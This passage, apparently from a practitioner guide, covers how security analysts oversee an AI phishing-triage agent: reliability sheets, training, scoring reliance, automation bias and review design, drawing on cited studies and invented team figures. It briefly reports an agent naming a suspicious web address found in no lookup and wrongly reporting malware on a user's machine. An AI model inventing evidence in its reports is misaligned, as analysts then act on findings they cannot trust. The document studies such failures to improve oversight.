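Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, proposed giving users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, which is the idea behind the reliability sheet. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) found groups of cases where an AI tended to fail, wrote descriptions of them automatically and taught these to users. The teaching made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model's help.

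Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They judge whether a pattern is worth teaching by two numbers:

coverage = wrong cases that fit the pattern / all wrong cases

error ratio = wrong cases that fit the pattern / right cases that fit the pattern

A pattern has high coverage if it accounts for many of the agent's errors, and a high error ratio if the agent is likely to be wrong on cases that fit it. A pattern such as "difficult emails" could have high coverage and still be useless, because it would also fit hundreds of emails that the agent got right.

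The invented team's shadow run produced 252 wrong phishing verdicts, including 28 missed cases. The table applies the two measures to the typical errors on the team's sheet. The counts for each pattern are also invented.

| Pattern (invented) | Emails that fit | Agent wrong | Coverage of all 252 errors | Coverage of the 28 missed cases | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged benign; no link; asks for a reply or a payment | 120 | 21 | 8% | 75% | 0.21 |
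| Judged malicious; bulk mail from a new supplier | 260 | 168 | 67% | 0% | 1.83 |

Stringham and colleagues used an error-ratio cut-off of 0.5, meaning that the AI is wrong at least one time in three, and noted that high-stakes work may need a lower one. With that cut-off, the invented team would teach the supplier pattern and drop the payment pattern. Dropping the payment pattern would be a mistake, because it contains three-quarters of the malicious emails that the agent let through. The team should calculate coverage separately for missed cases and false alarms, and use a much lower cut-off for missed cases.

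A one-sentence description of the payment pattern also helps analysts tell which benign verdicts to doubt. About one in six benign verdicts that fit the pattern is wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 of the agent's other benign verdicts on phishing. Only about four emails a day fit the pattern, so analysts can check all of them by hand and read the rest more quickly.

Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic ways to find patterns in an AI's errors, using data where they already knew the patterns. The simplest method, which did best overall, was to give a language model every case the AI had got wrong and ask what the cases had in common. The answers were often close to the known patterns, though not for every model and dataset. The clustering method from the 2023 study produced vaguer descriptions, which may be one reason the teaching in that study failed. A SOC could start with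 the language model method, provided that an analyst checks each description against new cases, because with only 28 missed emails a language model can easily find a pattern that is there by chance.

Stringham and colleagues then taught the 2023 study's descriptions to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants marked whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, studied its strengths and weaknesses, and then marked the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the AI would fail.

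Participants improved on average but got much worse on some topics. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People appear to have matched questions on those two topics to descriptions that didn't really apply. The study had no control group, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice. It is reasonable evidence that teaching error patterns can work, and stronger evidence that a loosely worded pattern can do harm.

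The 2023 study measured how often people got the right answer with the AI's help, whereas Stringham and colleagues measured whether people knew when to avoid it. Someone can know that the AI is weak on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves. This is less of a problem for experienced analysts, who can work the case by hand.

### A training sequence

The hypothetical team will introduce its agent for phishing only, so it trains its analysts on phishing. The shadow run gave the team 8,400 reported emails with checked answers. Before training starts, the team sets aside half of the agent's errors for testing, including 14 of the 28 missed cases, so that analysts don't see them during practice.

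The analyst first goes through the reliability sheet, ideally with someone who worked on the trial, then puts it away and writes down the situations in which the agent is likely to be wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) used a similar question in an experiment with a game, asking participants after each round where they believed each AI adviser had given wrong suggestions. The answers are an easy way to see a person's mental model, which is their working picture of when the system succeeds and fails. A good answer is specific, such as "it passes payment requests that have no link", whereas "it's sometimes wrong" is too vague.

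Then the analyst works through past cases. The screen shows the email, the agent's verdict and its evidence, and the analyst records whether the agent was right, and why, before seeing the answer, because almost any error looks obvious afterwards. A random sample of 100 cases would contain about three wrong verdicts and probably no missed case, so the team raises the share of wrong verdicts to perhaps one in five. It has to tell the analysts this, or they'll start live work believing the agent is wrong 20% of the time and redo far too many cases.

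After this practice, the analyst studies groups of the agent's typical errors. The team pairs each email the agent got wrong with a similar one it got right, such as a fraudulent payment request with a real supplier's question about an invoice. These pairs show where an error pattern stops. They are meant to prevent overly broad beliefs, such as distrusting Marvin on every small object, and the mismatches that Stringham and colleagues found.

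The test uses the cases the team set aside. Some of them should fit no pattern, because an analyst may have learned to reject everything that looks faintly familiar. An analyst who rejects a verdict also has to give their own, because the job requires correcting bad verdicts as well as spotting them.

Analysts who pass start live work on phishing, and those who fail go back to the practice cases. Newcomers should learn to work cases by hand first. At the university described earlier, the researchers gave the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, so that wrong information in a draft was less likely to go unnoticed. These analysts had all worked there for at least six months.

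An update to the agent can undo some of this training. Bansal and colleagues found in earlier experiments that switching to a more accurate AI could make the human and the AI perform worse together, because the new version erred on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. The team can run the new version on its stored cases and pick out those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Analysts need to see these cases before they use the new version, even if its overall score has gone up.

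### Scoring the test

Two analysts who agree with the agent equally often can differ greatly in how well they use it, so their rate of agreement is a poor way to score them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure people's use of AI advice, lists agreement as a measure of reliance and puts over-reliance and under-reliance in a separate category, appropriate reliance.

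Suppose the test has 100 cases. The agent gets 80 right and 20 wrong, with 12 missed cases and 8 false alarms. When analysts reject a verdict, they work the case by hand, and we assume for simplicity that they always get the right answer.

| Invented test result | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
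| Wrong verdicts rejected | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Missed cases caught | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Cases right in the end | 96 | 84 |

Both analysts accept 80% of the agent's verdicts and work the other 20 cases by hand. Analyst A finds 16 errors in those cases. Analyst B finds 4, as many as one would expect from picking 20 cases at random. B accepts 80% of the agent's verdicts whether they are right or wrong, so B's trust has no resolution. An analyst who accepted every verdict would get 80 cases right, only slightly fewer than B, without working any by hand.

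At the same rates, on a day with 300 phishing reports and 9 wrong verdicts, A would rework about 22 cases and miss about 2 errors, while B would rework about 60 and miss 7. Both would probably do worse in live work, because wrong verdicts are much rarer there than in the test and people look less carefully for things they seldom find.

The team should set a pass mark for each of the two shares, and a separate one for missed cases, before anyone takes the test. The test has too few cases for fine distinctions. An analyst who catches all 12 missed cases could still accept as many as 22% of such errors in the long run, calculated the same way as the upper bounds in the shadow run. So the test can identify somebody like B, but it can't rank two good analysts.

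*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter method. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could switch. The researchers counted only the cases where the two answers differed, because a participant who already agreed with the AI was hardly relying on it. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants switched to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they didn't switch to. This method shows how strongly the agent's verdict influences an analyst, but it takes longer and differs from live work, where the analyst sees the verdict first. The team could use it for a quarter of the test.

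### The first errors an analyst sees

Lee and See note that a person's initial trust comes from experience with similar situations, reputation and gossip. After that, trust depends partly on luck. An agent that is right 97% of the time has a 54% chance of making no errors in its first 20 cases with an analyst and a 12% chance of making two or more. In a team of eight using the same agent, about four analysts would see no errors in their first 20 cases, while about one would see errors in at least a tenth of them.

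Bad early results can lead analysts to abandon a tool. At Elastic, analysts stopped reading the agent's summaries because too many were wrong. They were right to stop, since the agent was wrong on 40% of cases, and the harder problem was getting them to look again once it had improved.

People also have trouble judging what one error implies about an AI's performance on other tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) builds on earlier research in which people who had seen an AI perform one task often failed to adjust their predictions of its performance on another. Such predictions are harder with current models, because they can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. An analyst who sees the agent miss an obvious phishing email may conclude that it can't handle any difficult one. The opposite mistake is likely when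 the invented team adds sign-ins to the agent's work, since months of good phishing verdicts will make it look dependable on a class where its ability is much less proven.

It is not yet known whether an error in the first week reduces SOC analysts' trust more than the same error in the third month. Training on known errors should limit the loss of trust in either case. Someone who has already studied 14 missed emails will probably recognise the next one as the familiar payment request, rather than as evidence that the agent is broken. The team can also circulate a short weekly list of the errors it has found, alongside the number of cases, so that people don't rely on whichever story they heard last.

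### What the university's analysts accepted

Banstola and colleagues studied how analysts used an AI agent in a university's security operations center (SOC). Two of the researchers worked shifts there and, over 14 months, built the agent around what they saw, used it on their own tickets, and then opened it to other analysts for the last four months. They briefed these analysts on the agent's abilities, limits and data sources, but didn't test whether the analysts could tell a good verdict from a bad one. Use was voluntary. By the end of July 2026, six analysts had put 108 tickets through the agent, and three of the analysts accounted for 100 of those tickets.

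Analysts barely used the agent for the first four weeks. It reported its lookups as text, and although the text was correct, analysts didn't want to put their names to it. One insisted on repeating the queries by hand, which defeated the purpose of having an agent. At the end of May, the researchers added a browser that opened the corresponding page for each lookup and saved a screenshot for the report. Only three tickets had gone through the agent before then. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

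The screenshots were persuasive because they had to come from the page itself. The language model writes the text of a report and can invent a convincing lookup result, but it couldn't produce images. Analysts had always attached such screenshots to their own reports for the same reason. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts will adopt an agent only if its output is quick to verify as well as accurate. This is believable, although the baseline was only three tickets and analysts were also getting used to the tool during those weeks.

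The agent can reach a wrong conclusion even when its screenshot is genuine. One alert linked to an online record of a known piece of malware as background reading. The agent looked up the record and reported the malware as found on the user's machine, though nothing connected the two. A screenshot of that record would still have been genuine. On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. Analysts should learn to check that evidence is genuine and that it belongs to the case in front of them.

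The analysts kept the agent's recommendation on 74 tickets (69%), about as often as its verdict (67%) but much less often than its text (91%). They usually either kept a draft almost whole or wrote the report themselves. Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge. Of the 40 tickets the agent called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those were for the same alert about Cloudflare tunnels. These tunnels make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students routinely set them up, but the agent couldn't get that information from any of its tools.

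Banstola and colleagues take the corrections as some reassurance that analysts weren't trusting the agent too much. They are less reassuring given that 34 of the 36 changed a verdict to a less serious one. By the published counts, analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. These may all have been right, but a wrong one would have been a missed case, and nothing in the ticket records would reveal it. The study shows that analysts questioned the agent's alarms, but not whether they could spot a wrong benign verdict.

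The study therefore measures adoption and provides little evidence about calibration. Nobody outside the team reworked the tickets, and the analysts read the agent's reasoning before deciding. They also chose which tickets to give it and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and suggest having independent analysts redo some of the tickets. Towards the end, one analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the agent's name. That could reflect well-earned trust or growing dependence, and usage figures would be the same either way.

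Analysts could also write their own instructions for the agent, and the final reports stayed closer to the drafts produced under these. The researchers scored the similarity between each draft and the final report. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines. The median was 98% for the 55 tickets run under analysts' own instructions, compared with 70% for the 38 run under the original instructions. It was 94% for the 15 tickets run under a revised standard version that changed only the report's layout.

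These figures don't show that the analysts' instructions made the agent more accurate. The instructions may even make its accuracy harder to know, because they also control the order of its lookups and when it abandons a line of inquiry. If an analyst changes either, the reliability sheet no longer describes the agent they are using. A new layout alone achieved nearly the same result, though on few tickets, so the invented team can let its analysts design the report and keep the investigation fixed.

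### Explanations and displayed confidence

Most agents also give a written explanation, a confidence figure or both. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025), who manages software engineers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared four types of explanation in an experiment with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type. The first type was a bar showing the AI's confidence, and the second was a rationale of two or three sentences. The third, the counterfactual, told participants what would have changed the recommendation, such as the address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth, the hybrid, showed the confidence bar and revealed a rationale on request.

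| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants did worst when they saw only a confidence bar, and 42% said they had glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. The counterfactuals helped them decide correctly but made the work feel much harder. The difference in accuracy between the counterfactual and the hybrid was not statistically significant.

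The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of these explanations is better than a verdict alone. The trust score, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire and measures how much people trusted the AI, whether or not they should have. Showing calibration would require comparing the alerts the AI got right with those it got wrong, and the paper doesn't separate them. Each result is also based on only 96 decisions of about 20 seconds each, far less than a real investigation takes.

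Its observation that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically still matters, because an agent built on a language model produces fluent rationales by default. Training should include several wrong verdicts with convincing explanations, so that analysts learn that a well-written explanation is weak evidence of a correct verdict.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) report in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* that badly aligned confidence displays greatly increase the number of missed attacks. Their evidence comes from a simulation with no human participants. They ran two conventional classifiers on a public set of network records and represented the analyst by a fixed rule, which escalated an alert at a probability of 50% or more in the baseline and 70% or more when the display was misleading. Raising the threshold can't reduce the number of missed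 attacks, so much of the result was built into the assumptions. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose an experiment with people but haven't run it.

Their recommendation is still sensible. They first adjust the classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right, and then tell the analyst whether the result is above a threshold set by how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. They assume it is ten times as bad, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. With the fifty-to-one ratio used earlier for the invented team's sign-ins, the threshold is just under 2%. A 5% chance of an attack is more than twice that, but an analyst who sees the alert marked "95% likely to be benign" may think it is safe to close.

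The invented team could replace the percentage with the test record for similar cases. Beside an email with no link that asks for a payment, the screen might read "Check by hand. About one in six of these verdicts was wrong in testing." Nobody has shown that this wording works better, but the team can find out with its existing test by showing the note on a random half of the cases and comparing how many wrong verdicts analysts reject with and without it.

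## Designing the human review so that it finds errors

The best evidence on how well analysts check an agent's phishing verdicts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, which sells the agent it tested.

### The Microsoft trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 outside security analysts 25 emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. He randomly divided the analysts into three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 got a queue that put the emails the agent had called malicious first. They saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The other 59 got the same order but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an agent had sorted the queue.

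The agent had judged all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so there were no errors to study and Bono planted some. He changed the verdict on a malicious email to benign and attached the kind of explanation the agent gives for a similar harmless email. Each queue contained one malicious email wrongly marked benign and one harmless email wrongly marked malicious, so 95% of the benign verdicts and 80% of the malicious ones were correct. The analysts who saw the verdicts also saw a notice with these two figures. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

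Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that their F1 score rose by up to 77%. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of malicious verdicts that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Bono calculated these figures for a workflow that nobody in the trial used, in which the agent closes every email it calls benign and analysts read only the rest. He also assumed that the agent makes no errors. If its precision and recall are 80%, the gain in F1 falls to 48%. If, in addition, 20% of the emails are malicious, the gain in speed falls to 3.1 times. About 83% of the gain in speed comes from analysts not reading the emails the agent calls benign, and only 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

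The assumption that the agent makes no errors is weak, because the pool held only 11 malicious emails. By the calculation used for the shadow run, an agent that catches all 11 could still have a miss rate of up to 24%. Bono writes that 80% is close to what Microsoft measured internally on large samples, so the smaller gains are more realistic.

The trial also recorded how analysts judged each kind of email when they read the whole queue.

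| | Without the agent | With the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the agent called malicious: analyst agreed | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless emails the agent called benign: analyst agreed | 65% | 86% |
| Planted error, harmless email marked malicious: analyst missed it | 48% | 54% |
| Planted error, attack marked benign: analyst missed it | 17% | 46% |

The trial did not show that analysts were less careful with the agent's malicious verdicts. The difference between 54% and 48% is not statistically significant, but each person saw only one such email, so the true difference could be as large as 25 points. Analysts also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but its totals fit only minutes.) They may have spent some of the extra time learning the task, because the malicious verdicts came first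 in their queue.

The review failed on the benign verdicts. Analysts who saw a "benign" verdict missed 46% of the planted attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict.

### How much of this is automation bias

Analysts without the agent caught more of these attacks partly because they were more suspicious of everything. They called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts with the agent. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one of the answers. Let *h* be the share of attacks that an analyst calls malicious, *f* the share of harmless emails that they call malicious, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

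sensitivity = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

A higher criterion means the analyst demands more evidence before calling an email malicious. For emails marked benign, the published percentages give a sensitivity of about 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it, while the criterion rises from −0.3 to +0.5. So analysts with the agent could tell attacks from ordinary mail almost as well as the control group, but they wanted much more evidence before contradicting the agent. These estimates are rough because each analyst saw only one planted attack of this kind.

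Some of that reluctance was reasonable. Under the trial's scoring, answering "malicious" raises the score on average only when the chance of an attack is above 20%, and according to the notice, that chance was 5% for an email marked benign. An analyst who wanted a high score therefore needed fairly strong evidence to overrule the agent. But at the fifty-to-one ratio used earlier for the sign-ins, a 5% chance would be enough to justify suspicion.

 

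Queue order may also explain part of the gap between 17% and 46%, because the benign verdicts came last, when analysts were more tired or rushed. The group that had the same order without verdicts could have settled this, but Bono's published comparison of errors leaves that group out.

A SOC can at least align reviewers' incentives by telling them how much worse a miss is than other errors and weighting misses accordingly when it assesses their work. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

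### Closing the benign cases or repairing the review

Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it classifies as benign, as Microsoft's product already does. He argues that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, so their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

Judging by his own numbers, it probably adds more than that. If an agent has 80% recall and analysts read only its malicious verdicts, confirming 88% of the attacks there, together they recognise 0.80 × 88% = 70% of all attacks. If the analysts also read the benign verdicts and catch 54% of the attacks among them, the total rises by 0.20 × 54% to 81%. The control group recognised 79%. Bono found no statistically significant loss of recall from closing the benign cases, but his trial was too small to rule one out.

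The same results support an alternative conclusion, which is to keep the review and fix it. If reviewers had caught 83% of the attacks among the benign verdicts, as the control group did, the total caught would have been 87%. But the trial didn't test that combination, and a better review may still cost more than it saves.

### What a review is worth

Let *q* be the chance that a benign verdict is wrong, *s* the share of such errors that reviewers catch, *M* the cost of a missed case and *R* the cost of one review. Reviewing pays when

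*q* × *s* × *M* > *R*.

Suppose that a missed phishing email costs the invented team $2,000 on average and a review costs $8 (eight minutes at $60 an hour). Suppose also that the agent's true recall is 95%, the lowest that the pass mark allows, and that it correctly clears 97% of harmless emails. The agent then misses 5% of the 10% of reports that are attacks, or 0.5% of all reports, and correctly clears 97% of the 90% that are harmless, or 87.3% of all reports. The chance that a benign verdict is wrong is 0.5 / (0.5 + 87.3), or 0.57%.

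Reviewers should review everything only if they catch more than about 70% of the errors, the rate at which a review returns the $8 it costs. Reviewers who catch 54% return 0.57% × 54% × $2,000 = $6.15 per review, while those who catch 83% return $9.45.

The answer changes with the error rate, as the table shows for the same costs.

| Benign verdicts under review (invented team unless stated) | Chance that the verdict is wrong | Return per review if reviewers catch 54% | Return per review if reviewers catch 83% |
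|---|---|---|---|
| All, with recall of 95% | 0.57% | $6.15 | $9.45 |
| All, at the error rate in the shadow run | 0.38% | $4.11 | $6.31 |
| Emails with no link that ask for a reply or a payment | 17.5% | $189 | $291 |
| All other emails, at the error rate in the shadow run | 0.10% | $1.04 | $1.60 |
| All, with Microsoft's figure of 80% for precision and recall | 2.2% | $24 | $37 |

At the error rate from the shadow run, reviewing every benign verdict would cost more than it saves, even with the better reviewers. Reviewing all 263 a day would take 35 hours and cost about $2,100, and would catch less than one attack a day. The four or so payment requests among them cost about $34 a day to review and contain three-quarters of the missed attacks. Careful review is clearly worth the cost for payment requests, but hardly any review is worth it for the rest.

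If the agent is as accurate as Microsoft's internal measurements suggest, the comparison goes against Bono's advice. Reviewing every benign verdict would return $24 for every $8 spent, even if reviewers missed 46% of the errors. The result depends on an invented cost per miss, but the review would pay for itself at any cost above about $670.

The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewers' own false alarms. The control group caught 83% of the planted attacks but also flagged 35% of harmless mail. At those rates, reviewing the whole pile gains only $1.45 per review before false alarms are counted, and that gain disappears if each false alarm costs more than about $4. Holding up a genuine invoice while somebody phones the supplier surely costs more than that. For the payment requests, review would still pay for itself even if each false alarm cost $900.

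A cheaper review also changes the answer. In the trial, analysts with the agent spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, which would cost $1.80 at the same hourly rate. But they were reading prepared screenshots and files, and didn't have to search logs or phone anyone.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than they did in the trial. One benign verdict in 20 was wrong in the trial, compared with one in 263 in the invented team's shadow run, and people miss a larger share of things that they rarely see. The planted attacks were also emails that the agent had originally recognised, and the attacks it misses are likely to be harder to spot.

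People searching for objects by eye miss a larger share of them when the objects are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

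Later studies have mostly confirmed it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but they could tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. The analysts in Microsoft's trial changed in much the same way when they saw a benign verdict. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, which often means that weaker results went unpublished.

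People who search for rare targets may also stop looking sooner, or stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

Extremely rare targets seem even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The invented team's rate of wrong benign verdicts, 0.38%, is between those two frequencies.

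These numbers come from people who scanned a picture for a few seconds, so they don't carry over to a SOC, where an analyst reads an email for several minutes. The shift would probably be in the same direction, though, because it comes largely from what people expect to find. This is another reason to concentrate the review on payment requests, where a reviewer has good reason to expect an error.

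### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. The largest figures on it come from coding agents, which ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

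A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most of the commands they approve are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission request, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

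Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no real consequences, so people probably do better with their own systems. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers were still clicking after 50 requests, if hasty ones got there sooner. Even so, a reviewer who has just approved 50 similar requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

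Users were far more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that people engage with a decision when it is large enough to think about, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In a SOC, an analyst shouldn't have to approve each lookup by a read-only agent. One review of the finished case is a better use of their attention.

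### Judging the case before seeing the verdict

The most direct remedy is to hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. Until then, the screen shows the email and the results of the agent's lookups, but not its verdict, explanation or confidence. The queue mixes emails the agent judged benign with those it judged malicious, so that their order doesn't reveal the verdicts. If the analyst and the agent agree, the case goes ahead. If they differ, the analyst looks again with the agent's explanation open, and a colleague decides the case if the analyst still disagrees with the agent.

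The control group in Bono's trial is the closest evidence on hiding verdicts, and it shows both the benefit and the drawback. At a false-alarm rate of 35%, hiding all 263 benign verdicts would produce about 90 disagreements a day, nearly all over harmless mail. Hiding the verdicts on only four payment requests would produce one or two. The second look should remove many of the false alarms, but the trial didn't include one.

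Hiding the agent's verdict doesn't make the review fully independent, because the agent still chose the evidence. If it searched the logs for the wrong hour, the reviewer sees the same empty result. The reviewer should run at least one lookup of their own. For a payment request, the obvious one is to check that the bank details match those the company already has on file.

Another option is to add a second reader. If two analysts each caught 54% of the errors independently, together they would catch 79%. On the payment requests, the second reader would add about $87 in value per email and cost another $8. But two people who have both seen the word "benign" will tend to make the same mistake, so the real gain is smaller. Laboratory studies of paired searchers have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps at all with rare targets.

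### Planted cases for reviewers

Airports test their baggage screeners on the job. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they have found it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

Planting cases may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter among similar shapes. Normally 10% of the displays contained a target, but in some blocks the researchers added 50 displays that all contained one, which raised the share to 25%. In the last of four experiments, students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets when the extra displays were included, compared with 68.7% when they were not.

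Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. For the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted displays, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the letter in the other 20%, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A SOC that plants only fake login pages should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting fraudulent payment requests.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the effect. Only one worked, which was to give short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

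Whether feedback helps or harms seems to depend on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result of every case made them more reluctant to report a rare target, probably because nearly all the messages confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on planted cases, so that a person who misses the target still sees it. A team should give feedback on planted cases and avoid routinely sending "correct, benign" messages on the rest.

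For the invented team, about 13 planted cases a day among the 263 benign verdicts would raise the share of wrong verdicts to 5%, as in Microsoft's trial. If analysts reviewed every benign verdict, the planted cases would add about $100 a day. If they review only the payment requests, one planted case every day or two is enough, because real errors are already common there. Each planted case needs a malicious email, a verdict of benign and a believable explanation. Most should copy the errors on the reliability sheet, but a few should be of other kinds so that reviewers don't look only for the listed errors.

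Analysts should know that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones they are. The system must reveal that a case is planted before anyone blocks a real supplier or phones a colleague about it, and must leave planted cases out of the agent's statistics.

The results also give the team a catch rate for the cost comparison. If reviewers catch 54 of 100 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 44% and 64%, which is below the 70% at which reviewing every email becomes worthwhile. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, this estimate will be too high.

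### Quick evidence and limits on pace

Evidence that an analyst can check at a glance makes a review quicker, and the university's analysts came to like their agent once it supplied screenshots. But such evidence hasn't been proven to help reviewers catch more errors. A screenshot shows what the agent found, and many missed attacks depend on something it didn't look for. For a payment request, the review screen could show the sender's address beside the one in earlier correspondence, and the new bank details beside the old. A missing record should be as visible as a match, so that the analyst doesn't mistake a blank space for a sign that the request is safe.

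The main reason to limit the number of reviews per hour is that a proper check takes time. If each one takes eight minutes, an analyst can do seven in an hour, and one who gets through 30 isn't checking them properly. When more cases arrive than the limit allows, the team should mark the excess as unreviewed, because a hurried approval records that a named person did a check that didn't take place.

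Slowing reviewers down is unlikely to be enough. Becker and colleagues list earlier attempts to make searches more thorough, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them which areas they hadn't looked at. Neither removed the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between studies with and without time limits. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, which is some reason to break up long runs of reviews with other work, but no good evidence supports any particular number of reviews per hour.

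### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use (amended text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, override it, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

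The article prescribes a particular form of review only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. For all other high-risk systems, the measures must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and migration. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

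Article 14 probably won't apply to most agents in a SOC. Critical infrastructure is one of the listed areas, but the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives AI that only monitors an energy grid's cybersecurity as an example of a system that isn't high-risk. The credit scoring entry in Springlex's copy of Annex III also excludes AI for detecting financial fraud.

The same annex does list AI that monitors and evaluates the performance or behaviour of workers. An agent that investigates suspicious employee sign-ins fits this description more closely than one that reads phishing emails, and so does an AI system that scores analysts on their planted cases. A team using either one needs legal advice well before December 2027.

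Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for focusing on providers, when the design and setting of the work also cause automation bias. Microsoft's trial lends this criticism some support. Its analysts had read that one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, and they still missed nearly half of the planted attacks.

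## Writing the rules for which cases go to the agent and which go to a person

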